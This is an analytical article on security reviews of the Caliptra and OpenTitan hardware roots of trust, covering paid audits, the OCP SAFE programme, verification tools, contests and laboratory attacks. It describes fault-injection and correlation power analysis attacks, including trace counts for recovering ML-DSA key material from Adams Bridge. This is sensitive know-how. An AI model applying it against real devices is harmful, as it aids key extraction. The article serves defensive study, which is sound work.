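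Rust does not prevent logic errors. The consultants compared the deletion flaw in DPE to a "use-after-free", an error common in C programs, in which code keeps using memory after freeing it. Rust normally prevents this, but DPE's leftover reference was a slot number, and the compiler cannot detect that a number refers to something that no longer exists. Rust also stops the program if firmware tries to read past the end of an array, so an attacker gets no data but may be able to disable the service by crashing the program.

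### Incomplete glitch protection

The consultants were less satisfied with Caliptra's defences against fault injection, which relied on a counter. Before calling a protected function, the code saved the counter's value and waited for a random time. The function added one to the counter. After another random wait, the code subtracted one and compared the result with the saved value. If a glitch had made the processor skip the function, the two values would differ and the firmware would halt.

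Developers had to mark each protected function by hand, and they had done so only in the ROM, which left the FMC, the runtime and the drivers that the ROM used without this protection. They had also missed the ROM function that decides whether to check for outdated firmware. A well-timed glitch there might have let an attacker load an older version with known flaws.

The counter also did not protect data. A glitch can flip a bit while the processor reads a fuse or a register, such as the one that records whether debug mode is on, even if every function runs correctly. Kisliakov and colleagues advised the developers to read such values several times, with random delays between reads, and to store important flags as patterns of several bits. OpenTitan's code already stores "true" and "false" this way.

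The consultants did not have time to look for every function that lacked protection against glitching. They compared adding these protections by hand to "playing whack-a-mole" and recommended hardware sensors that detect abnormal voltage or timing. Their findings came from reading source and compiled code, so they do not show how hard it would be to glitch a real chip.

### The October retest

NCC Group checked the fixes in the week of 9 October and found one more problem, in the glitch protection. For some sensitive values, the ROM was supposed to repeat its check after a random delay. The developers had put the delay and the second comparison inside a function, but a processor works out a function's inputs before it runs the function. The ROM therefore read the value a second time before the delay started, a fixed number of clock cycles after the first read. An attacker who could glitch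 the first read could glitch the second in the same way.

The developers had used this check to add the missing protection against outdated firmware, so that fix was weaker than it looked. They rewrote the check with an extra delay and comparison, and by 13 October the consultants had marked every finding as fixed.

In one case, "fixed" meant that the developers documented the behaviour. The DPE standard requires a new handle after each use, but it does not mention failed commands. The developers kept the old handle after a failure because the caller would otherwise lose access to its context. The findings table lists this item as "Risk Accepted".

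Two of the consultants' wider concerns were not on the list of findings. One was that an attacker might trigger a warm reset, which restarts the processor without clearing all of its memory, halfway through a firmware update. Caliptra's developers already had a public issue about warm resets but had made little progress on it. The other concern was that a different component had to load Caliptra's firmware, and Caliptra could not measure that component's own firmware. The consultants recommended that Caliptra load its own firmware.

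### How OCP SAFE works

Microsoft commissioned the review under OCP SAFE, a programme for security reviews of data-centre hardware. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, explains why the company set up the programme with Google and the Open Compute Project. Cloud companies were already hiring outside firms to audit their suppliers' firmware, but usually only the company that ordered an audit benefited from it. A supplier with several large customers therefore faced overlapping demands. Under SAFE, one review can serve all of those customers.

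The rules are in the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023). The device vendor chooses a firm from an approved list, commissions the review and negotiates its scope. A customer can ask for a review, but the vendor still makes the choice. There are three scopes, and each builds on the one before:

| Scope | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| 1 | Architecture and source code, including secure boot, handling of keys, and interfaces that an outsider can reach |
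| 2 | Boundaries between components inside the device that should not fully trust each other |
| 3 | Resistance to glitches and side-channel attacks |

IOActive (2026), one of the approved firms, places RTL review in Scope 3 and says reviewers should "ideally" do it. A SAFE review at a lower scope may therefore leave out the hardware design.

A committee approves the reviewing firms, based mainly on sample reports. A new firm gets one year on probation, and later approvals last one to three years. A firm may not audit a company that controls it, or have ties to anyone who sells vulnerabilities or exploits. The committee can remove a firm for serious mistakes, such as endorsing firmware with built-in passwords.

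Each review can produce two reports. The detailed report goes to the vendor, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and describes each finding, the amount of work done and any areas the reviewers did not fully cover. The public short-form report is a signed, machine-readable file that identifies the product and the exact firmware by its hash, states the scope of the review, and gives each vulnerability a brief summary and a score on the 0-to-10 CVSS severity scale. A data centre can compare this hash with the one a device attests to and confirm that the device is running the reviewed firmware.

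The short-form report gives little idea of what the reviewers found during the review. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) explain in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* that the firm publishes nothing unless the vendor asks. If the vendor has fixed everything, the short report has "no issues to report", so an outsider cannot tell whether the reviewers found no flaws or found two dozen that the vendor then fixed. Vendors can also delay the report, or leave out findings that need more time to fix, typically for up to 90 days. The short reports are "unredacted", as Bryankel described them, only after this embargo ends.

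Kondziela and colleagues stress that nobody passes or fails a SAFE review, although a firm can refuse to issue the short report if the vendor did not give it enough information. The Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* nevertheless tells vendors that their device will become an "approved product" once the reviewer submits its report, which buyers could easily mistake for a judgement on the device's security. *Open Compute Project*, by Tetrel, another approved firm, explains that a separate specification, OCP SOLID, sets minimum requirements because SAFE has none. Vendors declare whether they meet those requirements, and Tetrel checks the declarations during SAFE reviews.

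### Later reviews of Caliptra and OpenTitan

NCC Group published both a short and a detailed report on Caliptra 0.9. Much less has been published about later reviews. In its 2025 project slides, CHIPS Alliance describes Caliptra's RTL, ROM and firmware as SAFE-audited, but does not name the reviewers, versions or findings. IOActive mentions "ongoing work" on assessing Caliptra but gives no results. The index in Antmicro's *Caliptra Documentation* lists only one security assessment report.

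The code has changed a great deal since 2023. CHIPS Alliance dates version 1.0 to February 2024. Version 2.0 added post-quantum signatures, separate privilege levels in the processor core, a fuse controller and a second microcontroller for the host's own firmware. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the 2.1 hardware release that October. The 2023 review does not cover these additions. SAFE calls for an assessment of every production version of a device's firmware, though reviewers can limit a follow-up to what has changed.

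Tetrel offers a separate audit for companies that build Caliptra into their products and want to use its trademark.

OpenTitan has published less about commissioned source reviews, and the sign-off reviews for Earl Grey's engineering sample are internal. Outside laboratories test the chip, which is different from reading its code.

### PUFrt, a closed block under the same programme

PUFrt is a proprietary hardware block from PUFsecurity, a subsidiary of the memory company eMemory. It generates a secret for each chip from tiny manufacturing differences, stores data in one-time-programmable memory and supplies random numbers. Caliptra leaves these functions, among others, to the integrator. According to Design & Reuse's *PUFsecurity secures OCP SAFE approval for PUFrt semiconductor IP*, server-management chips from ASPEED already combine Caliptra with PUFrt. Caliptra's open design therefore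 depends on proprietary hardware for its root secret in those chips.

Tetrel completed a Scope 3 review of PUFrt on 29 July 2026. EconoTimes' *PUFsecurity’s PUFrt Gains OCP Approval With Two Low-Severity Findings* describes the results. Both findings concern fault injection, and both scored 1.0 on the CVSS scale:

- Injected faults could change configuration bits and expose stored values that should have stayed hidden. In a small percentage of attempts, the faults also changed stored bits permanently.
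- Injected faults might make the random-number generator repeat its output. Tetrel described this as a possibility and did not observe it.

Tetrel judged that either attack would take considerable specialist effort. The low scores may reassure most buyers, but a buyer who expects well-equipped attackers to have physical access to the chip would still want to know which values became visible and how often. The version of PUFsecurity's announcement that Design & Reuse published does not mention the two findings.

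NCC Group reported 26 findings in Caliptra and Tetrel reported two in PUFrt, but this difference does not show that PUFrt, the closed block, is safer. NCC Group reviewed three stages of unfinished firmware, while Tetrel tested one hardware block for resistance to physical attack. NCC Group's total includes informational notes and flaws that the developers had already fixed, whereas a SAFE short report can leave out repaired flaws. Outsiders can read Caliptra's code before and after each fix and judge whether the fix works, but for PUFrt they have to rely on Tetrel's summary.

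### What a paid review can establish

The Caliptra review is good evidence that a short, paid audit can find serious flaws. In about a month, two people found a way past the signature check in a boot ROM. The review is much weaker evidence about which flaws remained, because the consultants ran out of time to finish examining the unsafe blocks and searching for unprotected functions. A week of retesting produced another medium-risk finding, so more time would probably have produced more.

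Comparing the lists of two teams that work independently gives an estimate of how many flaws reviewers have missed. If each team finds 20 flaws and 10 are on both lists, each has found half of the other's, which suggests a total of around 40. The true number is likely to be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. SAFE makes this comparison less likely, since one of its aims is to spare vendors a second review of the same product.

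The interests of whoever pays for a review also matter. Microsoft helped found Caliptra and would have liked a good result, but it also planned to use Caliptra in its own cloud chips, so it had a strong reason to want the flaws found. A vendor that mainly needs a marketplace listing has less reason to choose a demanding reviewer or a broad scope, and the reviewer may hope for repeat business. SAFE's approval process limits these conflicts of interest but does not remove them.

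Some of the people behind the programme were also involved in its first reviews. The framework's revision history credits Eric Eilertson, Thordur Bjornsson and Jeremy Boone. Eilertson, at Microsoft, and Bjornsson, at Google, were the named clients for the Caliptra review, and Boone was one of its four authors. The report's detail and candour make it hard to argue that the reviewers were lenient, but readers can judge this only because NCC Group published it in full.

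The public SAFE reports are also a selected sample. A vendor can use an early review to find and fix problems, then publish only the last report, or publish nothing. Early reviews may well make the products safer, but selective publication means nobody can tell from the public reports how often reviewers find serious flaws in closed devices. In an open project, anyone who doubts a review can read the same code and look for what it missed.

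## Research tools tested on the public hardware design

Researchers who build tools for finding hardware flaws usually cannot test those tools on commercial chips, because vendors keep the RTL private. OpenTitan's RTL is public, and companies manufacture chips from it. Researchers can simulate the design, synthesize it into gates and try to prove properties of it while its developers can still change it. Some of this work has found new weaknesses in OpenTitan's own code. Other studies count how many planted bugs a tool finds, which measures the tool more than the chip.

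### Tracking where a key can go

Information-flow tracking is used to look for leaks that ordinary tests of a hardware block's output would miss. Cycuity, which sells a tracking tool called Radix, tried it on OpenTitan with the project's engineers and Ryan Kastner's laboratory at the University of California San Diego.

In *Security verification of an open source hardware root of trust*, Rizzo and Oberg examine the controller for the one-time-programmable (OTP) memory, which holds data for secure boot and attestation. The controller scrambles stored keys using RndCnstKey, a constant built into the circuit. Rizzo and Oberg state the confidentiality requirement for this constant as "RndCnstKey should not be read on the OTP outputs".

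To check such a rule, engineers need an exact definition of a leak. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, give the standard one. If *p* stands for the public inputs, *s* for the secret and *f* for the circuit, nothing leaks when

*f*(*p*, *s*) = *f*(*p*, *s*′) for every *p*, *s* and *s*′.

In other words, changing the secret never changes the output. An ordinary assertion cannot express this, because it describes a single run and the definition compares two. Tracking tools get around the problem by adding a "taint" bit to every signal, which turns on if the secret may have influenced that signal. The rule then becomes something a simulator can check:

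```
taint(RndCnstKey) = 1
taint(public inputs) = 0
assert always: taint(OTP outputs) == 0
```

The tool also needs rules for passing taint through each gate. In an AND gate with a secret input *a* and a public input *b*, if *b* is 0, the output is 0 whatever *a* is, so it should stay untainted. If *b* is 1, the output equals *a* and should become tainted. A cruder rule that taints the output whenever either input is tainted would never miss a leak, but it would raise many false alarms.

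Properly scrambled data depends on the key, so the strict rule would flag the OTP controller even when it works correctly. Rizzo and Oberg therefore report the narrower result that the key never reaches the controller's outputs in unscrambled form. They did find intermediate values of the key on the output of the scrambler, a component inside the controller. They judged the risk low because the controller protects those values before they reach its outputs, but OpenTitan changed the hardware anyway.

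This was a new weakness in the project's own code, though probably a minor one. The abstract of *Security Verification of the OpenTitan Hardware Root of Trust* (2023) mentions "weaknesses" and fixes that eliminate "vulnerabilities". The summary in IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025) mentions one potential weakness and one patch, which fits Rizzo and Oberg's account better.

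Taint tracking in simulation finds only the leaks that occur during the simulated runs, and the extra logic slows those runs down. On the largest processor that Fan and colleagues tested, the established tool CellIFT made simulation about 144 times slower. Their own tool, CEGAR-T, starts with crude taint rules and refines them only where they cause false alarms. Across six open processor designs, including OpenTitan's Ibex core, it cut the average slowdown from about 35 times to 1.8 times. Fan and colleagues measured speed rather than the number of new bugs found, but a faster tool lets engineers check many more runs before tape-out.

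### Searching the gates for weak points

A reviewer who reads only the RTL can miss weaknesses to fault injection. Before manufacture, a synthesis program converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the wires between them, and simplifies the circuit to save space. Many fault countermeasures consist of duplicate logic, which the program may remove as redundant.

Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues (2022), in *SYNFI*, therefore built a tool that examines the netlist. It works like this:

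1. The engineer selects part of the circuit, gives values for some of its inputs and outputs, and states how many faults an attacker can inject at once.
2. SYNFI makes two copies of that part and damages one. It might replace a NAND gate with an AND gate, which reverses the gate's output, or hold the output at 0 or 1.
3. It feeds both copies the same inputs and writes a logical formula. The formula is true only if the intact copy works normally, the damaged copy gives a wrong output and neither copy raises an alert.
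4. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, searches the inputs that the engineer left open. If it finds a solution, the fault gets past the countermeasure.

SYNFI repeats this for every gate, or every combination of gates, that the engineer wants to test.

The AES unit had no fault protection in the relevant control logic at the time. AES encrypts data in a fixed number of rounds, and using fewer rounds weakens the encryption. Of 18 possible single faults in the logic that counts the rounds, 10 changed the count. Most single faults in another small circuit could turn on the "output valid" signal too early and expose partly encrypted data to software.

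Nasahl and colleagues added several protections to OpenTitan. They tripled the control state machine and added a second counter that counts down, so the two counters should always add up to the total number of rounds. When they ran SYNFI again, none of 170,982 attempts with two simultaneous faults switched on the "output valid" signal undetected in the state they tested. With three faults, about 0.02% of 35 million attempts succeeded. The three-fault search took 38 hours on a 72-core server. The protected control module takes up more than four times the area of the original state machine.

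These AES findings are missing countermeasures, which MacDonald and colleagues would count as security-relevant bugs. Nasahl and colleagues also found a countermeasure that was present in the RTL but weaker in the netlist. Before OpenTitan enters a repair state that allows debugging, it erases its flash memory. The erase command uses four bits, 1001 for "on" and 0110 for "off", so an attacker should have to flip all four to suppress it. But the outer two bits always match, and so do the inner two, so the synthesis program merged each pair into one register. Two faults were then enough to suppress the command. A setting that forbids such merging restored the full protection.

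An auditor could have read the RTL for that command closely and found nothing wrong. The same applies to a counter that limits the chip to 24 changes of life-cycle state. Its last two values differ in three bits, but one gate drove all three, so a single fault could stop the counter from advancing. Nasahl and colleagues considered this attack impractical because it gives the attacker only one extra attempt.

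Most of the other protections held up. For example, an attacker would need seven simultaneous faults to jump directly into the repair state, as the designers intended. These guarantees apply only to the states and the number of faults that the engineer specified. SYNFI also does not model electrical timing within a clock cycle, and it analyzes the circuit before layout, during which other programs may simplify it again.

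### Proofs about Ibex and a tip from outside

OpenTitan protects its Ibex processor by running two copies of it. The second copy repeats the first one's work slightly later, and a comparator raises an alert if their outputs differ. Nasahl and colleagues confirmed that the comparator was still present after synthesis and would detect a corrupted program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. A second fault, in the comparator, could still suppress the alert.

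lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Pre-Silicon Security Simulation and Verification*, updated in June 2026, describes a later, closer examination of Ibex using fault-resistant partitioning, a method that lowRISC's security team developed with French and Austrian researchers and published in 2024. A formal analysis first locates where a given number of faults could defeat the hardware's protection. The researchers then inject those faults into a simulated Ibex while it runs software, to see whether an attacker could use them. The method found a real vulnerability in the two-processor arrangement, which OpenTitan fixed before tape-out.

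For side channels, OpenTitan uses CocoAlma, a formal tool that checks that a masked circuit never accidentally combines the random shares of a secret. CocoAlma cannot check whether the random numbers are good enough. In 2023, researchers from Bochum, Louvain and Leuven who were studying random-number generators for masking asked to analyse OpenTitan's AES unit with the tool PROLEAD. The unit passed, but the researchers noticed a potential weakness in the design of the mask generator, and OpenTitan replaced the generator before the first production tape-out.

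This is some of the best evidence for publishing a design. The researchers had no contract with OpenTitan and came to it because of their own work. Their tool found no problems in the design, and they then found this one through their knowledge of generators.

lowRISC now has a version of Verilator that can flip bits during a run, which lets testers repeat in simulation the experiments they perform on a real chip with a laser. The AES and KMAC set-ups for PROLEAD are in the public repository, but lowRISC offers some of the fault-injection tools only to companies at its Silver membership level or above.

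### Fuzzing

A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs and keeps the ones that reach new code, so it gradually reaches unusual situations. In *Fuzzing Hardware Like Software* (2022), Trippel, Shin and colleagues applied this to circuits by translating the RTL into a software model and running an existing fuzzer on it. A circuit does not crash the way a program does, so they needed another sign of failure, such as a violated assertion.

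The researchers tested five OpenTitan blocks. In four of them, the fuzzer reached more than 83% of the lines of code without any example inputs to start from. It also found all five bugs the researchers had inserted in less than ten hours. Four were synthetic bugs from a hacking contest, and the fifth was a real bug that they had reinserted. The experiment is good evidence that fuzzing explores hardware efficiently, but it found no new bugs in OpenTitan.

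### The HardFails experiment

The contest that supplied those synthetic bugs, Hack@DAC, also led to the most detailed comparison of people and formal tools. Dessouky, Gens and colleagues ran the 2018 contest with Intel and described it in *HardFails* (2019). Fifty-four teams, most of them academic, looked for bugs in two open designs with RISC-V processors, Pulpino and PULPissimo, rather than in OpenTitan. They had two months for Pulpino, the simpler design, and eight hours for PULPissimo. The organisers modelled the planted bugs on public CVEs and on mistakes that hardware engineers had caught before manufacture. The contestants also found bugs that were already in the designs.

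The researchers then tried to detect the PULPissimo bugs with two widely used commercial tools, one that proves assertions and one that searches for forbidden information flows. This was a best case for the tools, because the researchers knew where each bug was and wrote properties to target it. The table below gives counts from their list of 31 bugs.

| Bugs | Total | Found by formal tools | Found by contestants | Found by neither |
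|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 21 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Already in the design | 10 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Within one module | 15 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Across several modules | 16 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| All | 31 | 15 | 19 | 5 |

The contestants' total may be slightly too low, since Dessouky and colleagues elsewhere credit one team with two bugs that they list as missed. The zero for bugs already in the design is misleading because the researchers could list only bugs that someone had found, and nobody knows how many others PULPissimo contained.

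People and tools missed different bugs. Most teams easily spotted a line that used PULP_SEC, a setting that was always on, instead of PULP_SECURE, but the formal tools missed it. Only the formal tools found that the debug unit's password check compared just 31 of the password's 32 bits.

One bug, which no team found, made part of the memory bus ignore an error if it was still handling an earlier request. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, explains how an attacker could exploit it. While one program keeps making illegal memory requests, a second program requests protected memory. The bus lets the second program's request through because it is still handling the first program's errors. The attacker can then use that access to give a program full control of the system.

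### Why bugs between modules are hard to find

In one planted bug, the organisers gave two peripherals overlapping memory addresses, so that an untrusted one could reach the registers that control the whole chip. Each address range looks reasonable by itself, so a reviewer has to compare them to see the problem. A formal tool has to load the connections between them, which here meant loading 91 modules with about 10²⁰ possible states.

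Each extra stored bit can double the number of states in a design. When the researchers tried to load all of PULPissimo, the tool ran out of memory and crashed. Engineers usually deal with this by treating some modules as "black boxes" and ignoring what happens inside them, but if they choose the wrong modules, they hide the bug. Other bugs involve both hardware and firmware. In PULPissimo, the firmware set the storage location of an AES key, so nobody could tell from the RTL alone whether the key was in protected memory. Neither the contestants nor the formal tools found this bug.

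Dessouky and colleagues conclude that bugs spanning several modules are especially likely to escape detection. Their explanation is convincing, but their results support the conclusion only weakly. The formal tools found 12 of the 16 bugs that spanned modules and only 3 of the 15 that did not, presumably because the researchers already knew which modules to load. The contestants did slightly worse on bugs that spanned modules, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence.

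The data better support the conclusion that the hard part was working out which properties to test. The researchers wrote a suitable property for only 17 of the 31 bugs, even though they knew exactly what was wrong. Once they had a property, the tools nearly always found the bug. Working out what to test is also the hard part with the missing privilege check that ordinary coverage cannot reveal.

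The study also includes two flaws in Ariane, an open processor, that were not deliberately planted. One lets a program tell forbidden memory pages from unused ones by timing how long an error takes, which helps an attacker get around defences that hide where things are in memory. To rule out this leak, engineers would have had to analyse at least seven modules together and track their timing, which standard tools could not do. Ariane's developers acknowledged the flaw.

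### Contests built on OpenTitan

Hack@DAC grew into a series called HackTheSilicon, and its organisers have now held 15 contests with more than 1,600 participants. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026) covers three 2025 contests, all of which used OpenTitan. The organisers planted 50 bugs in 26 of its modules, including the AES unit, the flash and OTP controllers, and Ibex. Teams receive the altered design and commercial verification tools, and they must explain each bug's impact and demonstrate an attack.

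*Fixing Hardware Security Bugs with Large Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers planted bugs in three OpenTitan blocks by disabling countermeasures, then tested whether a language model could repair them. In the OTP controller, for instance, they stopped an alert from going off when another part of the chip reported an attack.

Planted bugs let organisers score everyone in the same way, because the organisers know the right answers. But a high score does not guarantee good results on real code, because a contest has many bugs and contestants know they are there. Suppose a tool flags 80% of faulty modules and 10% of sound ones. In a contest where 26 of 40 modules are faulty, it will flag about 21 faulty modules and one or two sound ones. If only one of the 40 is faulty, it will flag about four sound modules and may miss the faulty one.

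Planted bugs also tend to be small changes to code that was previously correct. A real bug may instead come from a requirement the designers never thought of, in which case no correct version has ever existed. In a contest based on OpenTitan, the correct version is online, so anyone can compare the two files to see what changed. The organisers require detailed reports to stop contestants from relying on this comparison alone, but a language model can now write a convincing report about a changed line.

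Rostami and colleagues tested how much comparing altered code with the original helps language models find planted bugs. They used two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, in four set-ups. In one, the model saw only the differences between the two versions and found 83% of the bugs. In the other three, it received the altered code and could retrieve related material from the original project, and it found 75% to 77%.

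The researchers then rewrote parts of the altered code without changing what it did, by renaming signals, rearranging the logic and adding harmless differences. This should have had little effect if the models were analysing what the circuit does. The table shows the results for two of the set-ups with the most extensive rewriting. The second set-up could also retrieve descriptions of common hardware weaknesses.

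| What the model received | Planted bugs found, before and after | Reports that were correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Only the differences | 83% → 54% | 67% → 16% |
| Altered code, with retrieval | 77% → 49% | 69% → 15% |

Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models mostly compare text and do little security analysis. The drop in correct reports after the code was rewritten is strong evidence that the original scores were inflated. After the rewriting, a user would have had to read five or six false reports for every correct one. But the models still found about half of the bugs, so text comparison can't fully explain their results. The rewriting also removed meaningful names, which human reviewers rely on too, and deliberately filled the comparison with harmless changes. Testing the models without access to the original code would have been a useful control, although a model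 may remember OpenTitan's code from its training.

Newer models would probably score higher, but the same doubt would apply to their scores as long as they can look up the original. MacDonald and colleagues ran a more direct test by giving AI agents the projects' own code and having them look for bugs that nobody had planted.

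## Physical attacks on finished chips

Tools that analyse RTL or gates work on a model of the chip, whereas an attacker with an oscilloscope or a laser works on the physical chip, whose behaviour also depends on its layout, manufacturing process, supply voltage and temperature. A reviewer can confirm from the source that a defence against power analysis or glitching exists, but has to measure the chip to find out how well it works.

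### What the source leaves open

Synthesis can undo masking, just as it can weaken fault countermeasures. Suppose a circuit has to compute *a* AND *b*, and the designers have split each secret bit into two random shares, so that *a* = *a*₀ ⊕ *a*₁ and *b* = *b*₀ ⊕ *b*₁, where ⊕ means "exclusive or". In a standard design that Saarinen (2025), in *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*, sets out, one share of the answer is

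*x*₀ = ((*a*₀ ∧ *b*₀) ⊕ *r*) ⊕ (*a*₀ ∧ *b*₁)

with *r* a fresh random bit. If the circuit works in the order of the brackets, no wire carries a value that depends on a secret. But the order makes no difference to the final answer, so the synthesis program may change it. If the program combines the two products first, it gets

(*a*₀ ∧ *b*₀) ⊕ (*a*₀ ∧ *b*₁) = *a*₀ ∧ (*b*₀ ⊕ *b*₁) = *a*₀ ∧ *b*

and one wire now depends on the secret bit *b*. To prevent this, lowRISC wraps such logic in special cells that the synthesis program may not rearrange, then checks the resulting netlist.

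A correct netlist can also leak. Signals reach a gate at slightly different times, so its output may briefly take on wrong values before it settles, and those values also use power. In *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware*, Iskander and Kirah (2026) encountered this problem in a 333-cell piece of Caliptra's post-quantum accelerator. Their tool proved three cells safe that the masking checker CocoAlma flagged as leaking. After checking the cells by other methods, they concluded that both tools were right by their own definitions, because theirs modeled only settled values and CocoAlma also included the brief ones.

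Faults are even harder to predict from the source, because the effect of a laser pulse depends on which transistors lie under the beam. lowRISC tests its FPGA copies only for side-channel leakage, because the results of injected faults don't carry over reliably to the finished chip. Small changes to the file that configures the FPGA can alter even the leakage measurements.

### How a leakage test works

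A trace is a recording of a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions during one operation. In the usual test, which Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut, in *Adam’s Bridge Side-Channel Protection*, describe, engineers record one group of traces with the same input every time and another group with random inputs. If the chip's power use does not depend on the data, the two groups should look alike. For each moment in the recording, the engineers calculate

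*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*v*₁/*n*₁ + *v*₂/*n*₂)

where *m* is a group's average power, *v* its variance and *n* its number of traces. A score above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a sign of leakage.

The number of traces determines how small a leak the test can detect. With two equal groups and the same noise in both, 10,000 traces in total can reveal a difference in average power of about 9% of the noise's standard deviation. A million traces can reveal a difference of about 0.9%, so detecting a leak one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many traces. A pass at a million traces means any leak was probably smaller than that limit on that board and under those conditions.

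Another limitation is that the test compares averages at one moment at a time, so it finds only "first-order" leakage. An attacker who combines measurements from two moments may still defeat a circuit with two shares, although this usually takes many more traces. A failed test shows that the data affect the power use, but an attacker still needs a way to use that leakage to recover the key. When researchers report an attack, the trace count is instead the number of recordings they needed to recover a secret, so a low count indicates weak protection.

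### OpenTitan in the laboratory

Fraunhofer AISEC tested engineering samples and production chips of OpenTitan's Earl Grey, assuming a very strong attacker with physical access to the chip. The testers exposed the silicon by chemical etching and precision milling. They located the security-critical parts by photon emission, the faint light that transistors give off when they switch. They then took side-channel measurements and injected faults with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. The targets included the Ibex processor core, the memory, the big-number unit and the other cryptographic accelerators. The testers tried to extract keys and to make the chip deviate from its intended sequence of steps. lowRISC supplied expertise and custom test firmware.

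Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* says the evaluation led to "several hardening measures" and better tools, which will benefit future tape-outs and deployments. Neither of the institute's two articles lists the measures or gives trace counts or success rates for injected faults. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the testers broke a protection or recommended a larger safety margin, or how many of the measures reached the chips now in Chromebooks.

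Fraunhofer AISEC calls the evaluation independent, but the laboratory is also an official testing partner of the project and worked with the design teams at Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton. That access probably made the tests more demanding. The laboratory's site is certified at EAL 7, the highest assurance level of Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products. This certificate does not cover the chip.

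OpenTitan publishes much of the software needed to repeat such work. One program runs on the laboratory computer, controls the oscilloscope or pulse generator and stores the results. A second runs on the chip and signals exactly when a sensitive operation begins. Some tests check a single small behaviour, such as whether a fault can make the processor take the wrong branch, while others attack the finished cryptographic library. lowRISC does its own power measurements and electromagnetic fault injection, and partners contribute laser equipment and more precise electromagnetic measurements.

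Fraunhofer AISEC says this lets third parties reproduce the results, but without published measurements, third parties would have nothing to compare their own with. The only general result from lowRISC is that its partners' tests on production silicon helped validate its use of CocoAlma to check masking.

lowRISC is still aiming for certification at AVA_VAN.5, the highest level of vulnerability analysis in Common Criteria. lowRISC's *Security IP* describes the hardware blocks as "designed to meet" certification requirements but doesn't name a certificate.

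AVA_VAN.5 may be harder to reach with an open design. Saarinen explains that evaluators give each attack points for the time, expertise, equipment, chip samples and inside knowledge it requires. To pass at AVA_VAN.5, a chip must withstand attacks up to 31 points. His example attack scores 28, including four points because the attacker needed sensitive design information. If that information had been public, the same attack would have scored 24, which is in the range for AVA_VAN.3 instead of AVA_VAN.4. A chip with a published design has to make up those points through the other factors, such as the time or equipment an attack requires.

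### Attacks on Adams Bridge

Caliptra 2.0 added Adams Bridge, an accelerator for the post-quantum signature scheme ML-DSA. To sign a message, it computes

*z* = *y* + *c* · *s*₁

where *s*₁ is part of the secret key, *y* is a secret used once, and *c* is a "challenge" that anyone can work out from the finished signature. The hardware first applies a number theoretic transform (NTT) to *c* and *s*₁, which breaks one large multiplication of polynomials into many small ones. Each small one multiplies a 23-bit number that the attacker knows by a 23-bit number that the attacker wants.

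*Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*, by Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, describes a correlation power analysis attack on this step. The attacker guesses one secret number, predicts how many bits of a register would flip in each signing operation if the guess were right, and compares the predictions with the measured power traces. Each number has only about 8.4 million possible values, so a computer can try them all. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh loaded the published RTL onto an Artix-7 FPGA and reported a 99.99% success rate with 10,000 traces. Earlier attacks of the same type on other hardware had needed 66,000 to 70,000 traces.

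Adams Bridge cleared its registers to zero between operations to avoid leaving secrets behind. This security feature made the attack easier because the attackers knew the registers' starting values.

The experiment recovered some of the secret numbers. The claim that an attacker could obtain the whole key depends on the method working for all 1,792 numbers in *s*₁, from which the rest of the key can be calculated. This is plausible because the same circuit processes all of them. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh also suggest that adding randomness to each signature would make the attack much less effective. That seems doubtful, since the attacker could still read *c* from the signature.

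The attacked version had no masking or shuffling and was not documented as resistant to side-channel attacks. Most specialists would have expected such a circuit to leak, so the useful result was how few traces an attacker needed.

#### The maintainers' response

Microsoft's engineers added two defences, masking and shuffling. They masked the multiplication and the first layer of the inverse transform that follows it. They only shuffled the later layers, so the circuit does the same calculations in a varying order. According to *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026), each layer has 64 possible orders. (Emre Karabulut, one of the Microsoft engineers, is a different person from the attacker Merve Karabulut.)

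Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues (2026) report in *Adams Bridge Accelerator* that masking requires six times the area and 37% more time per signature. In their leakage tests on an FPGA, the scores for the multiplication and the inverse transform stayed within ±4.5 for a million traces. They say this confirms the elimination of first-order leakage "in critical datapaths".

Other parts of the accelerator do leak, at least in simulation. In May 2025, Saarinen simulated version 1.0, using the number of bits that changed in each clock cycle as a proxy for power consumption. With 11,000 simulated traces, the score reached 185.5 when the accelerator unpacked the secret key, which it handles without masking. Smaller peaks appeared in the multiplication and transform circuits, and Saarinen thought these might be bugs. Microsoft's tests covered a later version, so they may not contradict his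 results.

The simulation shows very precisely where the leak is, but it has almost no noise, so a score of 185.5 doesn't mean the leak would be easy to use. Saarinen thought extracting the key might be "tricky", because Adams Bridge moves many bits at once and each contributes little to the total power.

The designers make a similar argument for leaving the later layers unmasked. According to Iskander and Kirah, the argument is that an attacker would have to guess two 23-bit numbers together, or about 70 trillion combinations. This is a reasonable defence against the kind of attack that Karabulut and Azarderakhsh carried out, but it is weaker against an attacker who first studies an identical device to learn what each value looks like, or who combines many small hints using the known structure of the transform. Iskander and Kirah point to published attacks of the second kind on other implementations.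 The designers do not claim that the masking is provably secure.

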